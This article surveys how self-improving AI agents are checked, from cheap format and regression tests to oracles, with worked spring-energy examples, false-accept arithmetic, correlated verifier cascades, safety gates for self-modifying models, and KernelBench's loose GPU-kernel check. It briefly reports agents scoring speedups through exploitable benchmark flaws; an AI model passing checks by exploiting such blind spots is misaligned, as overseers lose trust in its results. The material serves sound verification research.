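# Cheap functional checks and costly ground-truth oracles in self-improving agents

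## How a self-improving agent uses checks, and what kinds there are

A self-improving agent is a software system that changes part of itself and keeps the changes that pass a check. Most such systems today consist of a large language model surrounded by prompts, tools and control code. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) describes the practical motive for building them. Companies now host many agents that hold conversations and write to business systems. These agents fail often, through ordinary mistakes such as a wrong tool call or a missing confirmation, and engineers cannot read every log and repair every agent by hand. Some platforms therefore read the logs, draft a repair and release it automatically.

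A verifier is anything that determines whether an agent's output or proposed change is acceptable, such as a program, a test suite, a model or a person. Functional checks are verifiers that take few resources to run and need no trusted answer. They test form and operation, such as whether the output has the right format, whether the program finishes without an error and whether earlier results still hold. A ground-truth oracle compares the result with a trusted reference, such as a known solution, a high-precision computation, an expert's label or a measurement. Most of the resources an oracle needs go into producing that reference.

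### The loop

Suppose an agent maintains a short script that computes the energy stored in a stretched spring, ½kx², where k is the stiffness and x is the stretch. With k = 200 N/m and x = 50 mm, or 0.05 m, the right answer is ½ × 200 × 0.05² = 0.25 J. The agent proposes a new version of the script, the system runs it, and a verifier examines the output. If the new version passes, the system keeps it; otherwise the system restores the old one. The agent then proposes another version, starting from whichever one is in place.

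*Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey by Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), applies the same rule to the agent itself. If the system accepts the proposed agent, it becomes the agent at round t + 1; otherwise, the agent from round t is kept. An accepted mistake therefore stays in the system, where later proposals build on it and later comparisons use it as a baseline.

*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes one round of self-improvement for agents that write programs to play Atari games. A candidate program first has to pass basic validity checks. The system then runs the current program and the candidate on hidden test games, giving scores b and c. It accepts the candidate if c is at least b − δ, where δ is the larger of a fixed minimum and a fixed fraction of |b|. This rule blocks clear losses but doesn't require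 a gain. Each accepted candidate sets the next b, so small losses can add up over several rounds.

*LLM-AS-A-JUDGE IS NOT AN ORACLE* (Wahi, 2026) describes loops that rewrite prompts for contract review and code assessment, starting with the checks that use the fewest resources. Mechanical rules first reject obviously broken edits, then a language model grades the rest. An edit that passes both checks goes into the prompt, but it stays there only if the pass rate on the training cases is no lower than before.

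The change may be to an answer, a program, the harness or the model's weights. The harness is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a language model whose weights stay fixed. In the spring task, the agent could correct a number in its reply, edit the script, or add a standing instruction to convert all lengths to metres. A training run could also adjust the model's weights using worked examples that make this conversion. Zhou and colleagues count the correction and the edited script as task solving. For them, an agent evolves only if it keeps a change to its own components and that change helps in later work. A correct script is little evidence that the agent's next script will be correct. The same verifiers can still check both task solutions and changes to the agent.

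Changes also differ in how easily a system can undo them. It can undo a prompt edit by restoring the old text. Wang and Qi point out that after fine-tuning with no saved copy of the old weights, the system has to generate a new repair, which must pass the same verifier that accepted the mistake.

Verifiers also differ in how the system uses their verdicts. The system can use a verdict as feedback. In Wahi's loops, the model that drafted an edit receives the exact reason for a mechanical rejection and has at most three attempts before the system restores the last good prompt. A verifier can also act as a gate, so that a change goes ahead only if it passes. Guo and colleagues let their hidden audit return only one bit, accept or reject, because a numerical score could become a new target for the agent. In training, the verdict serves as a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's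 weights to make rewarded outputs more likely.

A single loop can use one check for feedback and another for training. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a model answers a problem, a second model with frozen weights criticises the answer, and the first model uses the criticism to revise it over several rounds. The training reward depends on whether the final answer matches a reference answer.

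### Four classes of error

A format error is output in the wrong form, such as when the spring script prints "a quarter of a joule" where the next program expects a number. A pipeline error is a step that fails or that the system skips. For example, the script might stop because it cannot open the file that holds k, or it might ignore the missing file and continue with a default stiffness. The second case is worse because the script gives no warning and still prints a plausible number.

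A regression error is something that used to work and no longer does. For example, an edit that adds support for millimetres might break the calculation for springs whose stretch is in metres. A numerical error is a well-formed result with the wrong value. Two numerical errors recur below. If the script does not convert millimetres to metres, it returns ½ × 200 × 50² = 250,000 J. If it converts correctly but omits the factor of ½, it returns 0.5 J.

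The classes overlap. An edit that changes a correct value of 0.25 J to 0.5 J introduces a numerical error, because the new value is wrong. It is also a regression error, because the value was right before the edit.

### The oracle problem

Comparing every output with the right answer would catch many of these errors, but often nobody knows the right answer. Software engineers call the difficulty of telling whether a program's output is correct for a given input the test oracle problem. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) collected 694 publications on oracles and related topics from 1978 to 2012. They report that researchers had made large advances in generating test inputs automatically, but much smaller ones in judging the outputs. The problem is hardest when somebody writes a program to find an answer that nobody knows yet. An agent that searches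 for an unknown result faces this problem for much of its work.

Barr and colleagues define the ground truth as a conceptual oracle that always gives the right answer, though nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. The concept still helps describe how a real verifier can go wrong. A false accept is a wrong candidate that the verifier passes, and a false reject is a correct one that it refuses. A verifier is sound if it makes no false accepts and complete if it makes no false rejects. Either property is easy to get alone, since a verifier that refuses everything is sound and one that passes everything is complete, but in general no verifier has both.

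The false-accept rate, α, is the share of wrong candidates that the verifier passes, and the false-reject rate, φ, is the share of correct candidates that it rejects. If an agent submits 50 wrong scripts and 50 correct ones, and the verifier passes 10 of the wrong ones and rejects 5 of the correct ones, then α is 0.2 and φ is 0.1. Wang and Qi use the letters this way, but Guo and colleagues write α for false rejection and β for false acceptance.

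### Verifiers from cheap to costly

The table lists common verifiers in order of increasing resource use, with what each needs and how it treats the two wrong answers. The order is approximate because a trial run of a large simulation can use more resources than a call to a language model.

| Verifier | What it needs | 250,000 J (no unit conversion) | 0.5 J (half left out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format check | A description of the expected output | Passes | Passes |
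| Trial run | One execution | Passes | Passes |
| Regression test | Outputs of an earlier version | Refuses, unless the stored output has the same error | Refuses, unless the stored output has the same error |
| Range check | A plausible interval | Refuses | Passes |
| Consistency check (double x, expect four times the energy) | A known relation between results | Passes | Passes |
| LLM judge | A model call for each verdict | Uncertain | Uncertain |
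| Comparison with a reference | A trusted answer for this input | Refuses | Refuses |
| Expert review or physical measurement | A specialist's time, or a spring and instruments | Should refuse | Should refuse |

A format check and a trial run need almost no knowledge of the task. Barr and colleagues call crash detection an implicit oracle, because it relies on the general fact that a crash is nearly always a fault. This makes it easy to apply widely, but a pass doesn't show that the answer is right. Both wrong spring scripts print a number and exit normally, so they pass both checks. *LOGICHUNTER* (Long, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes the same problem in the Python libraries that developers use to build agents. With many defects in these libraries, the code completes and returns well-typed output that violates the intended behaviour. Error messages are ambiguous too, because the same exception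 can come from a bug or from a caller who used the library wrongly.

A regression test compares the new output with a stored one. If the stored output is 0.25 J, the test catches an edit that breaks the unit conversion. But Barr and colleagues note that regression testing relies on the assumption that the previous version was right. Suppose the script left out the factor of one half from the start, so the stored output is 0.5 J. When the agent finds the mistake and adds the factor, the script returns 0.25 J, the regression test fails, and the system discards the repair. This is a false reject of the correct script, and the test will also produce a false accept for any script that preserves the old fault. Deliberate changes to the requirements cause a similar problem, because the old expected outputs no longer apply to the affected cases.

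A range check uses a little physics. Anyone who has handled a small spring would accept an upper limit of, say, 10 J on its stored energy. That limit rejects 250,000 J, which is about the kinetic energy of a family car at 65 km/h, but it passes 0.5 J. A tighter limit does not necessarily help. The force in this spring never exceeds 200 × 0.05 = 10 N, and it acts over 0.05 m, so the stored energy cannot exceed 0.5 J. A check with that limit still passes the script that omits the factor of one half, because the script's result is exactly 0.5 J.

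A consistency check tests whether results relate to one another as they should. Testers call the expected relationship a metamorphic relation. Barr and colleagues give the example of an exponential function, whose outputs for 0.3 and −0.3 must multiply to 1. For the spring, doubling the stretch should multiply the energy by four. This check catches a script that fails to square x, which returns 5 J for 50 mm, inside the range limit, but only 10 J for 100 mm. It misses both of the original errors, because each multiplies every result by a constant, which cancels when two results are compared. Testing more stretches would not help. A blind spot is a class of errors that a verifier passes however often it runs, and catching those errors requires a different verifier.

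A second program, called a pseudo-oracle, can help if its author works independently. For example, a program that adds up force times distance in small steps would return 0.25 J and disagree with the script that lacks the factor of one half. But if two otherwise correct programs both leave the stretch in millimetres, they agree on the wrong answer of 250,000 J.

An LLM judge is a language model used as a verifier. It can read the script as well as the output, so it may detect a missing half that no range check can find, but it may also miss it. Long and colleagues warn that small changes to the judge's prompt, or a model update, can reverse its verdict. They also say that a judge can practically handle only tens of test cases, while a conventional random tester generates thousands of inputs.

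Comparing the output with a reference answer catches both spring errors if the tolerance, the largest difference from the reference that the check accepts, is small enough. With a reference of 0.25 J, the check rejects an answer of 0.5 J when the tolerance is 0.001 J but accepts it when the tolerance is 0.3 J. A script that prints 0.25 for every input would also pass if that were the only reference answer, and each additional test input needs its own trusted answer. Where no automatic oracle exists, a person has to write the expected results or examine the outputs, and Barr and colleagues treat reducing that human effort as a research problem.

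A stronger check does not always take more time or computing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks verification signals in eight tiers by whether a pass implies that the claim is true and by how hard it is to get a pass for a false claim. Proof assistants, programs that check formal mathematical proofs line by line, are at the top, although each check takes little computing. Executable tests come next, followed by physical experiments or simulators. Human judgment is in the sixth tier because people are slow and open to persuasion, and a model's opinion of its own work is at the bottom. Formal proof ranks first because its subject matter is unusual, and someone must still confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. No proof assistant is available for a spring script or for most software.

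### What counts as ground truth

Scientific computing distinguishes two questions that a single reference answer tends to merge. Verification, in that field's narrower sense, checks whether the program solves its equations correctly, while validation checks whether they are the right equations for the object. The spring formula assumes that force grows in proportion to stretch. If this spring instead stiffens as it stretches, with a force of kx + cx³ and c = 40,000 N/m³, the stored energy is ½kx² + ¼cx⁴, or about 0.31 J. A script that returns 0.25 J has still solved its equation correctly, and a high-precision computation of the same formula will match it to any number of digits. Finding the mistake requires a measurement or an expert who knows how this spring behaves.

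A reference is therefore "ground truth" only because people use it that way, and it can be wrong. If someone mistakenly enters 0.5 J in the answer key, the comparison rejects every correct script and passes the one that omits the factor of ½. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats all oracles as heuristics that are useful for decisions but sometimes misleading.

References often come from mixed sources as well. Wahi needed quality scores for 54 directories of code. Senior engineers scored 15 of them and resolved their disagreements by consensus. Wahi then tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, and used it to label the other 39. Wahi acknowledges that agreement with this benchmark is therefore mostly agreement with a model, but the alternative was to have no benchmark.

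Physical measurements have the same problem, because someone has to interpret them. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, synthesised dozens of inorganic compounds, but Ding and colleagues recount that later scrutiny cast doubt on how it had identified the materials it made.

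## What theory says about imperfect checks

### The share of accepted candidates that are correct

The rates α and φ say how often a verifier errs on candidates that are known to be wrong or correct. To decide whether to keep an accepted change, an engineer needs the reverse: how likely the change is to be correct, given that it passed. That also depends on the prior p, the share of candidates that are correct before any check. A share p(1 − φ) of all candidates are correct and pass, and a share (1 − p)α are wrong and pass. Therefore:

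share of accepted candidates that are correct = p(1 − φ) / [p(1 − φ) + (1 − p)α]

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes, 100 of them correct, and the check has α = 0.3 and φ = 0. The check accepts all 100 correct changes and 270 of the 900 wrong ones, so 27% of the 370 accepted changes are correct. The share is this low, even though the check rejects 70% of the wrong changes, because wrong changes outnumbered correct ones nine to one at the start.

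The prior also explains two findings that seem to conflict. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, used the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, as the verifier and a much larger test suite as the ground truth. Across 17 language models, α rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Yet Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that on the same problems, passing programs were more likely to be wrong if a weaker model wrote them. Both can be true because a stronger model writes fewer wrong programs. For example, if a weak model is right 10% of the time and α is 0.05, 145 of 1,000 programs pass and 31% of those are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and α is 0.3, 930 pass and only 3% of those are wrong. As an agent improves, an α measured on its early proposals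 may be too low for its later ones.

The value of α also depends on which mistakes the candidates contain. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) deliberately damaged correct outputs and repaired the checks that missed the damage. The repaired checks passed none of 209 damaged outputs. The researchers then froze the checks and introduced new kinds of damage, and the false-accept rate rose to 23.3%.

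### Several gates in a row

A second gate helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first gate's. If its α is also 0.3, it passes 81 of the remaining 270 wrong changes, leaving 181 changes, 55% of them correct. The calculation is simpler in odds, the ratio of correct to wrong changes. The odds start at 1 to 9, and each independent gate multiplies them by (1 − φ)/α, here about 3.3. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) uses this rule to show that the number of gates needed grows only logarithmically with the reliability target.

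Suppose 90 of the 900 wrong changes pass every gate because they fall in a blind spot that all the gates share. Each of the other 810 passes any given gate with probability 2/9. The first gate still passes 90 + 180 = 270 wrong changes, so its error rate α is still 0.3, and measuring that rate alone would not distinguish this case from the previous one.

| Number of gates | Independent errors: accepted | Share correct | Shared blind spot: accepted | Share correct |
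|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 370 | 27% | 370 | 27% |
| 2 | 181 | 55% | 230 | 43% |
| 3 | 124 | 80% | 199 | 50% |
| 5 | 102 | 98% | 190 | 53% |
| No limit | 100 | 100% | 190 | 53% |

The first gate removes mostly the wrong changes that are easy to catch. The second gate therefore passes 130 of the 270 wrong changes that reach it (48%), and the third passes 76% of those that reach it.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, proves the general result. Each wrong answer has its own probability a of passing a gate. The share of wrong answers that pass k gates is mₖ, the average of aᵏ, and the share of accepted answers that are correct is p / [p + (1 − p)mₖ]. This reduces to Aksu's rule when a is the same for every wrong answer. If a varies, each gate adds less evidence than the one before. If a fraction b of wrong answers always pass, no number of gates can multiply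 the odds that an accepted answer is correct by more than 1/b. In the example b is 0.1, so the odds can rise from 1:9 to at most 10:9, which is the 53% in the table.

Even without a complete blind spot, reliability can fall far short of the independent prediction. In one of Han's examples, half the answers are correct at the start, α is 0.3, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. After ten gates, 1.8% of accepted answers are wrong, about 3,000 times the share the independent formula predicts.

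These results assume that φ is zero and that the gates are interchangeable, meaning that a given wrong answer has the same chance of passing each one. This describes repeated calls to one LLM judge, or to several judges with the same weaknesses, but not a test suite followed by a physical measurement, which can catch errors that the tests always pass. Han therefore recommends changing the model family or the source of evidence rather than adding more gates of the same kind.

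Han tested the theory only on simulated data. Two verdicts on each of an agent's wrong answers are enough to estimate the correlation, but the ceiling is much harder to estimate. One simulation compared a case where a tenth of the wrong answers always passed with a case where a tenth passed 97% of the time. The first case has a ceiling of 91% and the second has none. The two looked nearly identical with five verdicts per answer but could be told apart with 50.

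With real judges, the correlation depends on the task. Iyengar examined verdicts from eight LLM judges on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Taking the majority of nine calls instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, and the final results hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the majority accepted fewer wrong answers and more correct ones. With 64 candidates per question, majority voting raised the success rate there by 4.8 percentage points. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an LLM judge's repeated agreement with itself does not show that it is sound.

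When gates sometimes reject correct answers, adding more gates can lower the share of accepted answers that are correct. In another of Han's examples, half the answers are correct at the start, and a gate passes on average 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. The correct share peaks at 79% after five gates and falls to 62% after twenty. Some wrong answers pass almost every time, but few correct ones do, so a long series of gates eventually removes correct answers faster than wrong ones.

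This qualifies a theorem by Bhardwaj and colleagues that requiring candidates to pass an LLM judge as well as a deterministic check cannot increase the number of false accepts from a given set. The share of accepted candidates that are correct can still fall. Suppose the judge receives the 370 changes from the first example, 100 of which are correct, and passes half of the correct ones and 80% of the wrong ones. It accepts 50 correct changes and 216 wrong ones, so the correct share drops from 27% to 19%.

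### What screening saves and what it loses

Cheap gates remain useful below their ceiling because they can screen candidates for an oracle. Suppose a cheap check costs 1 unit and an oracle call costs 100. Sending all 1,000 changes to the oracle costs 100,000. Screening them first costs 38,000, with 1,000 for the cheap checks and 37,000 for the 370 oracle calls. Since φ is zero, the check rejects no correct changes, and the oracle still confirms all 100.

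A second gate with the same blind spot costs another 370 and leaves 230 changes for the oracle, which lowers the total to 24,370. More gates of this kind can't reduce the number of oracle calls below 190. Screening saves money whenever the share of candidates it rejects exceeds the ratio of the gate's cost to the oracle's, which here is 1%.

Suppose the screen also rejects 20% of correct changes. It then passes 80 correct changes and 270 wrong ones, at a total cost of 36,000. That is 2,000 less than before, but the agent loses 20 correct changes, and the cost per correct change kept rises from 380 to 450. The lost changes never reach the oracle, so they don't appear in its records.

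How much this matters depends on why the screen rejects correct changes. If the rejections are random, the agent can make up the loss by generating 250 more candidates. If they are systematic, as with the regression test that had stored 0.5 J, more candidates will fail in the same way. The agent can find out by sending a random sample of the rejected changes to the oracle. In this example, the screen rejects 650 changes, 20 of them correct. A sample of 65 costs 6,500 and contains two correct changes on average, although about one sample in eight contains none.

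Iyengar gives a real example of this loss in agents' patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. With one attempt per issue, the agent resolved 32.5% of the issues when it submitted every patch, but only 25.1% when it submitted just the patches that passed an LLM verifier at a threshold of 0.5. The rate fell because the verifier rejected correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. With four or more attempts, a strict threshold worked better. This score counts a wrong patch the same as no patch, so in a system where a wrong patch does damage, the filter could be worth using even with one attempt.

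### Repeated attempts and the best score

Many agents keep trying until an attempt passes the check. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability 0.1, and the check again has α = 0.3 and φ = 0. Each attempt then produces a correct accept 10% of the time, a false accept 27% of the time and a rejection 63% of the time. After at most five attempts, the agent has accepted a correct answer with probability 24% and a wrong one with probability 66%. Further attempts would split the remaining 10% in the same ratio.

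In Iyengar's general formula, the probability of success within N attempts is (a/s)[1 − (1 − s)ᴺ], where a = p(1 − φ) is the chance that an attempt is correct and passes, and s is the chance that an attempt passes, correct or not. This probability never exceeds a/s, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. The chance that at least one of the N attempts is correct approaches 100% as N grows, so a graph of that chance can overstate how much the agent's accepted answers improve.

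Stroebl and colleagues described this ceiling in 2024 and showed that answers also become less reliable with each attempt when tasks differ in difficulty. In their simple model, 58% of the tasks are easy and the rest are hard. An attempt succeeds 87% of the time on an easy task and 13% of the time on a hard one. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A program that passes on the first attempt is then correct with probability 84%. If the first pass comes on the second attempt, the probability is 58%, and on the third it is 42%. The probability falls because most easy tasks get a passing program early, so nearly all the tasks that need a third attempt are hard.

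More attempts do no harm if there is no penalty for a wrong answer. But if the penalty for a wrong program equals the value of a correct one, the third attempt in this model loses value on average. Stroebl and colleagues also generated 200 programs per problem with each of four language models. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for every language model. The experiment covered short coding problems with human-written tests, so the exact number may not carry over to other work.

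The same effect appears within a single problem. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the chance that an accepted answer is wrong as (1 − p)α divided by the pass rate. If α is 0.01 and φ is zero, that chance is 19% when one answer in 20 passes and 80% when one in 80 passes. Human experts re-examined accepted answers and found more false accepts on problems that had needed more attempts, while LLM judges underestimated the number. A training set built from rare successes can therefore contain many wrong answers.

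Some systems choose the candidate with the highest score instead of the first one that passes. Each score is the candidate's quality plus the verifier's error. Suppose quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates is then about 1.8 standard deviations better than average, but its score overstates its quality by the same amount. A larger search would still find a better candidate.

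That reassurance no longer holds if a few candidates can get extreme scores through a fault in the verifier. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 triggers a bug that gives it the top score. The top scorer will be one that triggered the bug about 1% of the time with 10 candidates, and about 63% with 1,000. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) proves that, for prompts a model rarely answers well, the chance of accepting a bad answer as good also rises with the number of candidates.

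Iyengar shows that with enough candidates, the accuracy of choosing the top-scoring answer approaches the share of correct answers among those with the very highest scores. That share can be higher or lower than the share among all accepted answers. With Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers into one score, choosing the top-scoring answer gave 86–93% correct answers on MATH-500, compared with about 81% with LLM judges. On GPQA it gave about 43%, compared with 46–49% from a single judge call.

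Iyengar proposes obtaining trusted answers for a small set of tasks, measuring the verifier's errors on them, and using those measurements to choose the number of attempts and the strictness of the check. In each setting tested, some version of this method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. The method relies on the measured tasks and models resembling the later ones. When Iyengar calibrated it on a few old systems, it badly underestimated newer ones. A self-improving agent creates the same situation when it replaces the versions that were measured with newer ones.

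### Statistical gates and proofs over the long run

A self-improving agent submits changes to its gate repeatedly, so even a small α eventually lets a mistake through. With α = 0.001 and 1,000 independent wrong proposals, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can limit this risk forever while the agent keeps improving. Scrivens requires the values of α to have a finite sum over infinitely many steps, as they would if α were 1/n² at step n. The acceptance rates for safe changes, 1 − φ, must also sum to infinity, so that the agent never stops accepting improvements.

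Scrivens argues that proof-based gates can meet both conditions but statistical gates can't. In his model, a statistical gate computes some features of a proposed change to the agent's weights and accepts the change if those features fall in a certain region. If safe and unsafe changes overlap throughout the feature space, shrinking the region to keep out unsafe changes also keeps out safe ones. He proves that the acceptance rate for safe changes, 1 − φ, is at most Cαᵝ, where C and β are constants and β is less than 1. Under his conditions on the overlap, if α falls as 1/nᵖ with p above 1, the acceptance rates for safe changes also have a finite sum. For example, suppose the features of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, and the values of α are allowed to add up to 1 over a million steps. The best statistical gate would accept only about 87 out of a million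 safe changes.

His proof-based gate starts from weights that an oracle has verified as safe with a margin m. Suppose a proof shows that moving the weights by a distance d changes the system's behaviour by at most L × d. All weights within m/L of the starting point are then safe, and the gate accepts only those. It therefore accepts no unsafe proposals (α = 0). If half of the safe proposals fall within that distance, it accepts 500,000 out of a million safe proposals.

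The contrast depends heavily on what information each gate uses. A statistical gate that used distance from the verified weights as its feature, with a threshold of m/L, would make exactly the same decisions as the proof-based gate. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because no unsafe change lies within that distance and so the overlap assumption fails. The theorem limits any gate, however it was designed, whose evidence leaves safe and unsafe changes mixed together. Scrivens also acknowledges that the theorem may not apply to discrete changes, which include edits to code and prompts.

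The theorem also assumes that the evidence about each change stays limited. Suppose the gate in the bell-curve example ran 23 tests on each change, with independent errors and each as informative as the original test. The combined evidence would separate safe from unsafe changes by √23 (about 4.8) standard deviations. The gate could then accept half of the safe changes while keeping α at one in a million. If the tests share a blind spot, adding more of them won't achieve this, for the same reason that extra gates fail in Han's model.

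The risk condition also has a gap. Scrivens notes that if α falls more slowly, for example as 1/(n ln² n), its sum is still finite, but his impossibility proof no longer works and a statistical gate may meet both conditions. He relies instead on a limit that applies to any fixed number of steps. He calculates that this limit grows slowly, but the calculation assumes normal distributions with a fixed separation, and other distributions can give different rates.

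The proof-based gate can accept infinitely many changes, but all of them lie within a fixed distance of the same verified weights. To go further, the agent needs an oracle to verify a new starting point. Scrivens calculates that for a model with about 7 billion parameters, that distance leaves room for about two training steps.

The guarantee also depends on L being right. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, Scrivens estimated L from 100 random directions and multiplied the estimate by five as a safety factor. He counted a model as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 altered models he tested inside the region were safe, but that result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. Of the 100 models he tested outside the region, 92 were also safe, but the gate would have rejected them.

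## Seeded faults and re-tested GPU kernels: what numerical checks miss

A GPU kernel is a short program that runs on a graphics processor, where thousands of threads each compute part of one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. A few kernels account for most of the time it takes to run a neural network. Jaber and Jaber (2026) estimate in *AutoKernel* that matrix multiplication typically takes 60 to 80% of a large model's GPU time, and that an expert may need weeks to tune one kernel for it. Kernel tuning suits self-improving agents because a program can time each new version and keep the fastest.

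A fast kernel must still compute the same thing as the code it replaces. Later layers of the network use its output, so a wrong value can spread through the model without raising an error. Engineers usually have a reference version of the operation written in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. The reference can produce an answer for any input, so trusted answers, usually the hard part of an oracle to get, are easy to get here. Wrong kernels still pass when the inputs chosen for comparison don't expose the error or the accepted difference is too large.

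The accepted difference can't be zero, because computers round after each addition, so the result depends on the order. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Adding 1 twice therefore changes nothing, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. A kernel often splits a long sum among its threads and adds the parts in a different order from the reference, so two correct programs can disagree slightly.

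### KernelBench's original check

KernelBench, a set of 250 kernel-writing problems, became the standard test for this work in 2025. Its original check runs the candidate and the reference on five random inputs, all of the same fixed shape. It accepts the candidate if every output value satisfies

|output − reference| ≤ atol + rtol × |reference|

where atol is an absolute tolerance and rtol a relative one, both set to 0.01. If the reference value is 1, the check accepts an error of up to 0.02, or 2%. If the reference value is 0.05, the limit is 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0105, which is 21% of the right answer.

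The check is ineffective when the correct values are much smaller than its absolute tolerance. *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of softmax, an operation that turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. One KernelBench problem applies softmax to 393,216 numbers, so the average share is about 0.0000025. The absolute tolerance is about 4,000 times larger than that, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes every trial.

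The inputs also limit what the check can catch. KernelBench uses inputs between 0 and 1, so they are never negative. ReLU, a common operation, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. A kernel that omits ReLU therefore gives exactly the right output on these inputs, and the check misses the fault.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that KernelBench overstated agents' ability to write correct kernels by 31 percentage points, because its random inputs covered too few cases. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* that their own agent's average speedup on KernelBench fell from 3.13 to 1.49 times once they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. They built a replacement, robust-kbench, which tests each kernel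 with several input settings and starting weights. They also used LLM judges to screen kernels before the hardware test. The judges were right 82% of the time about compilation errors, 80% about memory errors and 73% about numerical errors, on sets of only 30 kernels each.

Developers use the results of such checks to rank models, and now also as rewards when training models to write kernels. Three studies from 2026 therefore tried to find out what the checks miss.

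### Nine bugs planted by hand

In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) tested 15 correct kernels and nine with a deliberate bug of a kind that language models are known to make. All nine faulty kernels passed a check at one fixed input shape. Sarkar then used fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically generated inputs. Each kernel ran on 30 inputs of varying shapes in each of two number formats, and its outputs were compared with a 64-bit reference. Fuzzing caught all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. When Sarkar added one faulty kernel and one correct one and ran the set on five types of GPU, the verdicts were the same on all five.

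One of the bugs appears only when the input's shape leaves the last block partly filled. A softmax kernel processes its data in blocks and pads any unused places in the last one. The padding should be minus infinity, which adds nothing to the total, but the faulty kernel uses zero, which counts as an extra number. If a block holds four numbers and the input is three zeros, the faulty kernel returns ¼ for each instead of ⅓. It failed none of 10 tests with regular sizes, but six of 10 with sizes chosen to leave a partial block.

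Other bugs in the set produce wrong outputs at almost every shape. One kernel omits a factor of ½ from GELU, another common operation, so it returns twice the right value, as one of the spring scripts did. Sarkar says the fixed-shape check missed such bugs because its tolerance was larger than the error. KernelBench's tolerance is too tight for that on ordinary inputs. Under the formula above, a doubled value passes only if the right value is at most about 0.0101, and GELU gives values up to 0.84 for inputs between 0 and 1. Sarkar's fixed-shape check must have used a looser tolerance or much smaller values, so the nine passes are weak evidence about KernelBench.

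The sample is also small. Even if the nine bugs had been chosen at random, catching all of them would be consistent with a true detection rate as low as about 72%. Sarkar chose the bugs and doesn't claim to measure how often a real model makes them.

### Ten thousand faults made by rule

Du and colleagues used mutation analysis, a method from the 1970s in which researchers make many small changes to correct programs and count how many of the faulty versions a test catches. They started with correct kernels for 188 KernelBench problems and applied 124 rules for changing the code, such as replacing a plus with a minus or skipping the last pass through a loop. This produced 10,303 altered programs.

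Some changes do no harm, and a test should pass them. The researchers therefore counted a fault only if they had found an input on which the correct kernel passed the comparison and the altered one failed. They discarded 1,594 programs that did not compile and 456 that were duplicates or equivalent to the original. Of the remaining 8,253, they found such an input for 7,384.

KernelBench's original check caught 6,136 of these (83.1%) and missed 1,248 (16.9%). The status of the other 869 programs is unknown. If all of them are harmless, the false-accept rate α on this collection is 16.9%, and if all of them are real faults, it is 25.7%. The rate differs greatly between kinds of fault:

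| Kind of fault | Example | Faults counted | Missed by KernelBench's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A plus becomes a minus | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | The kernel swaps two axes | 749 | 14.4% |
| Semantic | When two maxima tie, the kernel reports the last one | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary | The kernel skips the last partial block | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | Threads no longer wait for one another | 400 | 27.8% |
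| Precision | The kernel stores a result in 16 bits instead of 32 | 271 | 78.6% |

The published counts add to 7,362, slightly below the total. Arithmetic faults are easy to catch because they change almost every output. Boundary faults stay hidden when the data size is a multiple of the block size, as it usually is in KernelBench. Synchronisation faults appear only when some threads get ahead of others, which rarely happens on small, regular workloads.

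The precision figure depends largely on one rule, which stores results in a 16-bit format. This rule produced 183 of the 271 precision faults, and the check missed 169 of those 183. It missed about half of the others. Rounding to 16 bits normally changes a value by at most 0.05%, far less than the tolerance, but values above 65,504, the largest number the format can hold, become infinite. A user whose values stay small may never notice this fault, but larger values could make another user's model fail completely.

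The overall rate of 16.9% therefore applies only to this mix of faults, nearly half of which are arithmetic. If an agent made equal numbers of arithmetic and precision mistakes, the same check would miss about 44% of them.

Du and colleagues then scored other checks. Two of the scores come from a slightly larger pool of 8,215 faults, which includes some from whole neural networks.

| Check | Faults detected | Effect on correct kernels |
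|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, five random inputs | 83.1% of 7,384 | Not reported |
| KernelBench-Verified, a hardened version from 2026 | 8.5 percentage points more than KernelBench, on 8,215 | No rejections reported |
| A fuzzer with values spanning six powers of ten | 86.2% of 8,215 | 107 rejections |
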